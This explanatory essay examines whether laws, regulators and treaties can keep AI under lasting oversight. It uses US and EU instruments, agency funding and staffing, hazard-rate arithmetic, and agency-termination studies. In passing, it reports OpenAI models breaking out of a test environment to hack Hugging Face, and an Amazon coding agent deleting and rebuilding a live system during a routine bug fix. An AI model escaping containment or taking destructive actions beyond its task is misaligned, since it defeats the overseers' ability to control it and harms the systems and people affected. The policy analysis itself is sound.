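# Why laws and regulators may not keep artificial intelligence under stable oversight, and what is proposed instead

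## What AI oversight consists of, and who can change it

AI governance consists of the laws, agencies, agreements and company promises through which people try to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Most of it is recent. Britain set up its AI Security Institute, a government team that tests advanced AI models, in November 2023. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission describes on its *AI Act* page as the "first-ever legal framework on AI", came into force in August 2024. Some critics doubt that such arrangements can work for decades as governments and the technology change. Assessing that doubt requires knowing what the arrangements consist of and who has the power to undo them.

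Oversight is the continuing ability of people outside an AI project to learn what it does, judge it, and correct or stop it. Because the ability must continue, an inspector who got in once but cannot go back is no longer overseeing the project.

Governments oversee AI in two ways, which they usually combine. A policy-based approach governs AI through rules such as statutes, executive orders, regulations, codes and treaties. The EU's AI Act, for example, places duties on companies that sell or use AI in Europe, with fines for those that ignore them. An institution-based approach relies on standing bodies with staff, money and powers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in leading models before their release, and counts ten other countries that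 have set up similar bodies.

A body's mandate is the task and the powers it has, in law or in practice. The Institute's mandate is to test and advise, and it cannot license or ban a model. Oversight mixes rules and bodies because rules need people to apply them. The AI Act, for example, would do little without the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models (the large models behind chatbots and similar products).

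### Who can undo what

Some instruments of oversight are much easier for a later government to remove than others. The United States is a good example because many of the leading AI companies are there and Congress's researchers have described how these instruments can be removed.

A voluntary commitment is the weakest form of oversight. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed one called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text allows for the promises to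 be turned into law later, but until then a company can withdraw without going through any formal procedure.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president that binds federal agencies until a president changes or revokes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of an order on whether federal contractors had to tell their workers that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, and Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama each reversed their predecessor's policy within weeks of taking office, in 1993, 2001 and 2009. President Trump likewise revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that Congress can also cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power Congress delegated. An order also cannot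 spend money that Congress has not approved. In his first week in office, Obama signed an order meant to begin closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, but it was still open fifteen years later.

Guidance is an agency's statement of how it interprets the law or plans to use its discretion. It generally lacks the force of law, and an agency head can withdraw it about as quickly as a predecessor issued it.

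Formal regulations, which have the force of law, take longer to make and repeal. To make one, an agency normally uses a process called notice and comment, in which it publishes a proposal, gives the public time to respond (generally 30 days or more), and then issues a final rule that answers the significant objections (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* states that repeal generally takes the same steps. Anyone injured by the repeal can then sue, and the agency must show the court a "reasoned analysis" for the change, according to the Service's *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016).

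A regulation can be repealed without public comment in two ways. Congress can overturn it by a joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which it has done 42 times by the count of its audit agency, the GAO. An agency can also skip public comment for "good cause". The Congressional Research Service reported in 2016 that courts had typically rejected this justification when agencies used it to repeal rules. The White House has since relied on it much more. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* describes a presidential memorandum arguing that agencies could "immediately repeal" certain rules without comment, and an October memo urging them to look for "facially unlawful" regulations to remove that way. How much the comment requirement still protects regulations depends on how courts rule on such repeals.

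For the United States, then, the ladder looks roughly like this:

| Instrument | Who can end it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Any signatory, for itself | None; the signatory stops complying |
| Executive order | The president in office; Congress, where the order rests on power it delegated | A new order, with immediate effect; or a statute |
| Agency guidance | The head of the agency, often at the president's direction | Withdrawal, usually without public comment |
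| Formal regulation | The agency; Congress; a court | Notice and comment, plus reasons that survive a lawsuit; or a joint resolution with the president's signature; or a judgment that the rule is unlawful |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional | A majority in both chambers and a signature, or two-thirds of both chambers against a veto |
| Constitutional provision | Congress and the states together | An amendment: normally two-thirds of both chambers, then three-quarters of the states |
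| Treaty | Each country for itself; all the parties, if they want to change the text | Notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause; or renegotiation |

The president cannot repeal a statute alone, which is its main advantage over everything above it in the table. Constitutional provisions are even harder to repeal. Americans have repealed an amendment only once, when they ended Prohibition in 1933, but the US Constitution has no provision about AI.

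Treaties are hard to place on the ladder. Their text is very hard to change because the other parties must agree, but leaving one can be easy. Most modern treaties, including the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, let a country withdraw by giving notice. The United States needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, yet President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by a group of senators. A single country may well find it easier to leave a treaty than to repeal an ordinary law.

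Procedures for changing laws vary by jurisdiction. The British Parliament can repeal any statute by a simple majority. Amending an EU law requires a proposal from the Commission and then the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The EU had still amended the AI Act by the Act's second anniversary.

Oversight measures that are hard to revoke also tend to be hard to adopt. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI policy in American states, found that an order telling agencies to list the AI systems they use faces fewer legal and drafting tests than a statute giving people a way to complain about those systems. The statute has to withstand lawsuits, including federal challenges to state regulation. So states often adopt the easily revoked measure first, and sometimes it is the only one they have.

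### What a body needs in order to work

A rule can remain in force even when nobody is able to apply it. A body that oversees AI needs legal authority, money, skilled staff, and access to what it oversees. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades national policies on much the same points. Its scale for authority runs from an oversight body with no specified independence and no distinct legal powers over AI to one with guaranteed independence, its own rule-making power, broad powers to investigate, and direct means of enforcement. It grades funding and expertise separately, which is sensible because a legislature can grant sweeping powers without funding the staff to use them.

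Legal authority comes first because a body without it can only advise. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) found no US agency with the power to restrict frontier AI (the most capable models) at the source, for instance by stopping a company from publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The aviation regulator can deal with AI in aircraft and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices, but restricting the models themselves would take an "explicit and unambiguous" grant of power from Congress. The federal standards institute, NIST, can write AI standards but cannot punish anyone for not following them.

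Of the things oversight requires, funding is the one a hostile legislature can remove most quietly. The clearest example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created by statute in 1972 to give it independent advice on science and technology. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, and it closed, but Congress never repealed the statute. A legislature can also underfund an office without closing it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

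Skilled staff are harder to provide than money because AI companies want the same people and pay more. In August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit due to use the office's new powers had 36 people. For comparison, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites METR, a research organisation that employs 30 people just to test AI models for a fairly narrow set of dangers. The same work cites a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 full-time posts and the whole team implementing the EU AI Act to 200.

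Despite its small staff, the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Sending questions takes little work, though. It will be harder for 36 people to read the answers, check them against the models, and defend a large fine in court.

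The shortage also exists outside Brussels. *Between Niti and Nyaya* quotes an interviewee who said that some commitments in state AI policy "would require too much effort and human capacity" from the people meant to carry them out. An existing office can add an inventory of AI systems to its routine reporting, but a complaints process with real authority needs new staff and new legal standing.

Oversight also depends on access, because an overseer who cannot examine a model, its test results or the company's records has to rely on what the company chooses to disclose. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article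 in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports his complaint and lists the powers the AI Office could use from August 2026: demanding documents, evaluating models and obtaining access to them, ordering corrective measures, and imposing fines.

Britain's AI Security Institute advertises staff from the leading companies and "priority access to top models", but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that this access depends on the companies' goodwill because the institute has no legal power to compel it. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of the power to stop. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had already called in July for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for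 release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

By this definition, losing any one of the four can end oversight. Without access, outsiders cannot learn what a project does; without skilled people, they cannot judge it; without authority, they cannot correct or stop it; and without money, none of this continues for long. In Britain, the Institute has done useful work for three years without powers of compulsion because companies let it in. If they stopped, Britain would lose most of its insight into unreleased models, even though no law had changed and no minister had announced anything.

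A law can come into force without the people to apply it. EU member states were supposed to notify the Commission of a single national contact point for supervision by 2 August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to Yicai's article. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI depend heavily on national authorities. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators have some responsibility for AI harms but no single body co-ordinates them.

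### Stable is not the same as unchanging

Oversight is stable when it keeps working towards its purpose through changes of government, industry and technology, even if its rules change along the way. The forms of oversight furthest down the table, which are the hardest to change, are therefore not necessarily the best.

The US government crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the results, and sets national safety standards. Officials can change the dummies, speeds and pass marks as cars change, but the oversight is stable because its purpose, reducing deaths in crashes, stays the same. By contrast, a law might require developers to report every AI model they train with more than a fixed amount of computing power. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less, those models will go unreported, and the law will have failed even though its wording is unchanged.

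An older argument for leaving room to revise rules comes from David Collingridge. Just Security's essay *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the AI Act was still a draft, recalls the dilemma he described half a century ago. Early in a technology's life, control is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised putting less effort into prediction and more into keeping decisions flexible or reversible. A government that took this advice would want rules it could correct, but a later government could use the same flexibility to remove them.

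Some changes to AI oversight are hard to classify. In 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and to ban AI systems that generate sexual imagery of people without their consent. The delay may have been sensible, given how few national authorities were ready, or it may be the start of a retreat. The answer depends on whether, when the new dates arrive, outsiders can learn more about these systems and do more about them than they could before.

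Stable oversight can fail in four ways. A lapse occurs when a rule or body ends through repeal, expiry, abolition or loss of funds. A difficult repeal procedure does much to prevent lapses but little to prevent the other three failures. In a mandate change, which political scientists call conversion, the body survives but is given, or comes to pursue, a different purpose. Capture occurs when the regulated industry's influence on the people who make or apply the rules leads to an outcome against the public interest. Obsolescence, or policy drift, occurs when the technology changes but the rule stays the same, so the rule no longer serves its purpose.

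## The argument that oversight by rules and agencies wears out

In any one year, most laws stay in force and most agencies keep doing their jobs. The case against relying on them for decades is about what happens as the years add up. It has four steps:

1. Oversight must hold for as long as AI could do irreversible harm.
2. Every rule and every body has some chance of failing each year, through lapse, mandate change, capture or obsolescence.
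3. People do not always repair a failure in time.
4. So oversight that rests on rules and bodies alone will probably fail at some point while people still need it.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The service was restored, and anyone who oversees such agents could learn from the mistake. But Bollinger and colleagues warn that a loss of human control over AI may be irreversible. If it is, forty-nine years of successful oversight would not make up for a single year in which oversight failed.

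### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

Some people who doubt that agreements last still propose one. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until 2040. Its six authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (Axios, *First look*, 2026), also considered a complete stop but doubted that it would hold. *A short summary of AI 2040* gives the main reason as "treaties can't last forever", citing the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after thirty years. It also quotes the authors' view that even a well-run stop "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so", after which the race would resume.

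Their preferred plan has the same weakness. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, they put the chance that their own deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%, which a steady risk of about 6% a year would produce. Friedman thinks better inspection cannot fix this, because establishing whether a country is keeping its promises does not give it a reason to keep accepting the deal as its leaders, technology and relative power change.

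Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* calls domestic law that depends on a friendly administration "a house built on sand". Its main example is President Biden's AI order, which did not last through the first week of the next presidency. The essay argues that people who write laws should assume their opponents will one day administer them.

*Why I think pause is impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a mathematical version of the argument. It argues that rivals keep an agreement because they expect to go on dealing with each other, and that the first to build superintelligence could end that relationship for good. As computing power grows and more competitors enter, the post claims, the chance that someone builds it in a given year will not shrink towards zero, so the chance that nobody has yet built it must fall towards zero over time. A commenter replied that the danger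 may shrink in the meantime as people learn to build such systems more safely.

The economist Robin Hanson has nearly the opposite worry. In *AI pause regs look risky*, he expects AI regulation to last "quite a long time", because regulators will keep expressing concern and agencies tend to widen their scope. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives the precedent of America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which tightened its requirements until new plants became uneconomical. The commission opened in 1975 and still exists. If agencies had a 5% chance of failing each year, only about one in thirteen would last fifty years. But a single agency that is famous for its persistence is weak evidence of how long agencies usually last.

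*Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive* objects that pessimists overlook how much law already exists. The EU, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all passed AI statutes within about three years. This is a good answer to the claim that competition makes AI law impossible, but a weak one to the claim that rules wear out. Even if each rule had a 5% chance of failing each year, 86% would still be working after three years.

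### What the arithmetic shows

The hazard rate is the chance that something still in force ends or fails within the next year. Call it h. If it stays constant, the chance of lasting T years without a failure is (1 − h)^T. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real law:

| Hazard rate | Still working after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 90% | 82% | 61% |
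| 5% a year | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% a year | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses the same curve to explain why AI agents fail more often at longer tasks. A long task is a series of steps, and failure at any step can end the attempt. For a law, the corresponding steps are elections, budgets, lawsuits and new inventions.

The table also shows that a rule can have some chance of failing every year and still probably last as long as people need it. With a 1% chance of failure each year, a rule is more likely than not to last 50 years. Showing that a rule will fail while people need it therefore requires evidence from actual laws and agencies that the yearly chance of failure is high enough to make this likely.

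Rules also wear out at different rates. *Between Niti and Nyaya* contrasts the EU, which put people's right to challenge AI decisions in legislation, with Canada, where the equivalent protection rests on a directive that the executive can amend. But ease of repeal isn't the only factor. The same study found that American requirements for agencies to disclose their use of AI, which began as executive action, persisted across administrations.

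Revisions should not count as failures in the hazard rate. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends that governments write AI policies with built-in ways to revise or withdraw them. Counting each revision as a failure would produce a very high hazard rate for a system that was working as intended.

### How long the danger lasts

The argument fails if AI could do irreversible harm for only a few years. A safeguard with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 77% chance of lasting five years. But the period has to be short. The deal in *AI 2040* begins in 2029, and the same safeguard would have a 57% chance of lasting the eleven years to 2040.

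The danger might end if researchers learn to make powerful AI safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of AI development that separates two sources of danger. One is the use of an AI system of a given ability, which adds danger each month. The other is the training of a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes the danger from training but not from existing systems, while safety research reduces both. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of ability to about 36% of what it would have been.

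The 36% follows from the scenario's assumptions. If research did work that well, oversight would have to hold for years rather than generations, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same distinction, says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Hanson sees little reason to expect dramatic progress soon. He adds that people mostly learn to control things by trying to control examples of them, which a ban on powerful AI would prevent.

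Philosophers call the most general form of the hopeful view the "time of perils" hypothesis. It holds that the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. *High risk, low reward* argues that this hypothesis lacks good support. The paper grants that international institutions founded today might last several centuries, but questions whether they or their descendants could last millions of years. Even lasting several centuries would be hard, since an institution with an even chance of surviving 500 years could have no more than about a 0.14% chance of failing each year.

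Of the objections, only a short danger period can defeat the conclusion outright, and nobody can yet predict with confidence whether technical research will make it short. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, plan for a long one. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is meant to last until the technical problems are solved, "potentially decades".

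### Whether rules grow safer with age

A new agency has few allies, but over time it gains staff, routines, court rulings in its favour and companies that have already paid to comply. If these protect it, its hazard rate should fall as it ages, and the constant-rate formula will underestimate how long it will last.

How much this helps depends on how fast the rate falls. Suppose a rule's hazard rate starts at 5% and drops by a tenth of its current value every year. The rule has about a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, and almost the same chance of lasting forever. If the rate stayed at 5%, its chance of lasting fifty years would be 8%. If the rate falls more slowly, to half of 5% in the second year, a third of 5% in the third, and so on, the rule is certain to fail eventually. But it still has an 80% chance of surviving fifty years and a 69% chance of surviving a thousand, so the certainty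 that a rule will fail may not matter in practice.

Agencies as a group can appear to become safer with age even if no individual agency does, because the fragile ones fail first. If half of all new agencies had a 1% chance of failing each year and half had a 20% chance, about 10% would fail in the first year. After ten years most of the fragile ones would be gone, and only about 3% of the survivors would fail in the following year. Measured lifespans of agencies and policies therefore need careful interpretation, and the survival rate of old agencies cannot simply be assumed to apply to a new AI regulator.

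AI may also push the rate the other way. In Gan's model, two countries pause AI development while one is six months behind the other, but both keep doubling their computing power every six months. A country that secretly resumes research at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier. By the end of the second year, it needs less than six. The other country therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the price of monitoring extends the deal to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out a deal from the start.

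These dates depend on invented payoffs and a stylised race, so they are not a forecast of when a real treaty would collapse. But the mechanism is plausible, and Hanson describes a version of it for ordinary regulation. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year for four years. A regulator that wants to control everyone who can build a system of a given power must therefore watch more and more people. If its budget and legal reach stay the same, it will cover a shrinking share of them. He worries that the regulator would instead keep expanding until it covered most software and hardware.

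The claim that oversight will *probably* fail would be wrong if the hazard rate dropped quickly enough. For AI, the evidence that it will drop is an analogy with older agencies, and there are specific reasons to expect it to rise.

### Repair, and what happens in the gap

People can restore oversight after it fails. If working oversight fails with probability h each year and people restore lapsed oversight with probability r each year, it is in force for a share r/(h + r) of the time in the long run. With a 5% failure rate and a 20% repair rate, that share is 80%. On average, oversight works for twenty years, then lapses for five before people restore it.

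Repair doesn't change the chance of getting through fifty years without any gap, which is still 8%, but it shortens the time people are exposed. Starting with oversight in force, they would spend about nine of those fifty years without it. Suppose each of those nine years carried a 2% chance of an irreversible disaster (another invented figure), and years with oversight carried none. The chance of disaster over the fifty years would then be about 16%. That is still alarming, but it is far below the 92% chance that oversight fails at least once, which is a separate claim.

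Nuclear arms control offers some evidence that oversight can lapse and that it can be restored. Just Security's *Arms control after New START* notes that for long stretches of the Cold War no ratified treaty on strategic weapons was in force. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979 and never brought it into force, but both largely observed its limits until 1986. START I took effect only in 1994. After it expired in December 2009, fourteen months passed before its replacement, New START, came into force. New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Ibrahim, 2026, *From Treaty to Uncertainty*).

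So restraint can outlast the law that required it. This was possible in the 1980s partly because each side could count the other's missile silos from space, with or without a treaty. AI is harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues' plan relies on locating chips, tracking new ones and monitoring what they do, and much of that would stop if inspections ended. A lapse in an AI agreement could therefore remove both the rule and the means of detecting a breach.

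American AI policy shows that oversight, once removed, may be only partly restored. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government until it was revoked in January 2025. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a framework under which companies can share models with federal evaluators. A Hoover Institution paper notes that the framework is voluntary, that the order rules out its use as authority for compulsory licensing, and that Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft. This partial restoration took seventeen months, while the lagging country in Gan's model needs twelve to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

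Legislators can make rules faster to fix by planning for changes in advance. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) finds that most of the prominent AI frameworks include ways to change them, such as the EU's power to alter its list of high-risk uses. But it is unclear what information would lead the EU to add or remove an item. Without an agreed trigger, officials can delay fixing a gap in the rules while they argue about whether it exists.

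Quick repair weakens the argument but does not defeat it. Oversight will still probably fail at some point if the hazard rate is high and the danger lasts. Whether a failure leads to disaster depends on how long oversight takes to restore and how much a developer can do in that time.

### One overseer or many

If any single safeguard may fail, an obvious remedy is to have several. If three independent safeguards cover the same AI project and each has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all three fail in that year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. This works only if people repair each failure before the next. If nobody does, there is a 79% chance that all three will have failed within fifty years.

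It also works only if the safeguards are independent. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several at once, such as a change of government or a financial crisis. If there is a 1% chance each year of an event that disables all three, the chance of losing them all in a year rises from 0.0125% to about 1%, some eighty times higher. Over fifty years, even with prompt repairs, the chance of losing all three together at least once is about 40%.

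Common causes of failure are easy to find in AI oversight. Governments that seem to check one another may change their minds together. Lawfare describes how the G7, a group of seven large democracies, gave growing attention to AI safety and then scaled it back in favour of prosperity. Laws need not follow what governments say at summits, but the shift suggests that national politics move in step. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a warning that dependence on a few giant cloud companies could spread a breakdown in governance across many AI systems at once.

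Common causes matter to an old dispute about whether to concentrate oversight in one body or spread it among many. Critics call a central body a single point of failure, because whoever abolishes or captures it ends or controls all oversight at once. Asterisk makes this case against leaving American AI oversight to the executive branch, and argues that Congress, courts and state enforcers should share the authority. It concedes that dispersed power would also slow down a future administration with good policies, and that some local experiments would be unwise.

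Defenders of centralisation reply that having many separate regulators encourages a race to the weakest rules. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, favour many centres of authority, but they note the industry's warnings that compliance costs will drive AI development to laxer jurisdictions. Companies have an interest in giving these warnings, which don't show that development has actually moved. Scher and colleagues make a stronger version of the point, which holds even if no company relocates. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years.

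Both sides can be right, because the effect of adding overseers depends on what they oversee. Adding them makes oversight safer when they all watch the same project, since a developer escapes only if every one of them fails, but more fragile when each watches different projects, since one failure is enough to leave some developer unwatched. For example, if ten countries each supervise only their own companies, and each has a 5% chance of stopping in any given year, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will stop that year.

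Central control has a similar complication. Scher and colleagues would put their agreement under a small council, initially just the United States and China, because fewer parties can change the rules faster. That should help with repair, but an agreement that needs both members ends if either one leaves. If each had an independent 5% chance of leaving in a given year, the agreement would have an almost 10% chance of ending that year.

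Oversight is more likely to last when regulators overlap. A company that sells a model in Europe and America can face regulators in both places, and one can keep asking questions if the other stops. Overlap gives much less protection against a developer that keeps a powerful model in-house in a country with few rules. Bollinger and colleagues propose to fill part of this gap with an international network, independent of AI companies and of any single government, that would look for publicly visible signs of AI systems acting outside human control. They suggest starting it with philanthropic money. The network could survive an election in any one country, but if its branches all relied on the same donor, a single funding decision could close them all.

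## Lapse: when a rule or an agency comes to an end

How long oversight lasts depends on how often rules and agencies end. Political scientists have measured this, and their results seem to conflict. More than half of the federal agencies that the United States created in the half-century after the Second World War were gone by 1997, but most of the policies that American states narrowly adopted by referendum a century ago are still in force.

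Legislators can end a law by repealing it or by letting it expire. Some laws contain a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless the legislature renews them. The American law on independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior officials, had one. Congress let the law expire in 1992, revived it in 1994, and let it expire for good in 1999. A sunset clause makes a law easier to end because opponents only have to keep a majority from forming to renew it, instead of assembling a majority to repeal it.

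A government can also abolish an agency, or leave it in law but remove its funding. A country can withdraw from a treaty. In February 2019 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia, and the treaty ended six months later.

### The 2023 order on AI

President Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025. Its most demanding part, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. Each company had to describe what it was training or planned to train, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something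 harmful. Until the government published guidance on such tests, companies had to include whatever they had found about biological weapons, software attacks and the model's ability to copy itself.

The duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days, so officials would have known about both the largest models and the places where someone could train the next one.

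The order required the Commerce Secretary to keep updating these thresholds, so its drafters had planned for obsolescence. The reporting duty was much less protected against an election. It rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives presidents certain powers over industry. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the next expiry date was 30 September 2025. Even if the Democrats had kept the White House, Congress would have had to vote within two years of the order to keep the reporting duty in force.

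The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, as the news site MeriTalk reported, and the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it on the first day of the new presidency. Before then, officials had tried to make the order's reporting duty more durable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have written the duty into federal regulations, but the bureau published it only in September 2024, and it was still a proposal when Biden left office.

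Much of the rest continued after that day. Three days later Trump signed a second order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), which told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever got in the way of American "AI dominance". Where they could not do so at once, they were to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. For two budget-office memos on how agencies use and buy AI, the order asked only for revisions within 60 days. The replacements, which appeared that April, kept the requirement for agencies to appoint AI officers and list their AI systems. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up days after Biden's order, also survived, with a new name and purpose.

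For a while after Biden's executive order on AI was revoked, lawyers could not tell which of the rules based on it would stand. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* named two final rules in doubt that were based at least partly on the order, one on algorithms in health software and the other on exports of AI chips. The chip rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a senior Commerce Department official told staff not to enforce it, although the department had not yet published a formal notice of repeal.

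Trump's voluntary framework of June 2026 brought back part of what Biden had required. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that officials have no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials have since completed the detailed framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that when the White House presented September's industry accord and a further order, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

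Biden's reporting duty did not let officials block a launch, and neither does the new request, but the two differ in what officials can learn and when. Under the old duty, a company had to report a large model while still planning to train it, whether or not it meant to sell it. The new request is tied to release, so the government may never learn of a powerful model that a company uses only in-house.

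### Small offices with few friends

In 1995, Congress cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science for twenty-three years. The Republican leadership said it was saving money. But Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, say many Republicans had long resented the office for expanding into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. This resentment did the office no harm while Democrats ran Congress. In January 1995 Republicans took control of the House for the first time in forty years, and the office closed later that year.

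The office cost about $22 million a year, a trivial share of a $1.5 trillion federal budget. Its low cost did not protect it and may have hurt it. It licensed nobody and paid no benefits, so no industry or group of voters stood to lose much when it shut.

Offices for future generations have the same problem more acutely, because the people they serve have not been born. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and gave it the right to demand information from ministries and comment on bills. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, and it later abolished the post. Hungary's ombudsman for future generations started work in 2008 and could take environmental cases to court. Since 2012 the holder has been a deputy to the general ombudsman, with weaker powers. In France, the explorer Jacques Cousteau chaired a council for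 the rights of future generations from 1993 until 1995, when he resigned over the resumption of nuclear tests and the council went dormant.

Others have lasted. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The Finnish committee consists of sitting members of parliament, who can defend it there. Three of the five bodies lost their powers or stopped working within about five years, but five cases are too few to estimate the risk reliably.

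### How often agencies end

Political scientists no longer think that government agencies last more or less forever. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman compared the American agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, and found only 27 closures among 421 agencies. But his method missed any agency that opened and closed between those years, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1950.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this by following agencies from their creation. Lewis used the US government's manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory commissions, research institutions and bodies shared with other countries. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed. A new name or a move to another department was not enough on its own.

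By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies had ended. Lewis gives this as 62%, a figure many people have repeated, but 251 is 59% of 426. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a short summary of the paper, gives the correct percentage. Lewis also says that 38% of the agencies survived, which is consistent with 62% ending, but the 175 survivors were 41%. He doesn't explain the discrepancy. Two years later, Carpenter and Lewis cleaned the data, dropping temporary agencies, two courts and some bodies that turned out to be advisory, and counted 227 endings among 398 agencies, or 57%.

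In Lewis's data, the agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years and 251 of them ended, a hazard rate of roughly 3.8% a year. At a constant 3.8%, one agency in seven would last fifty years. The percentages above are not hazard rates, because some agencies had fifty years in which they could have ended and others had only one.

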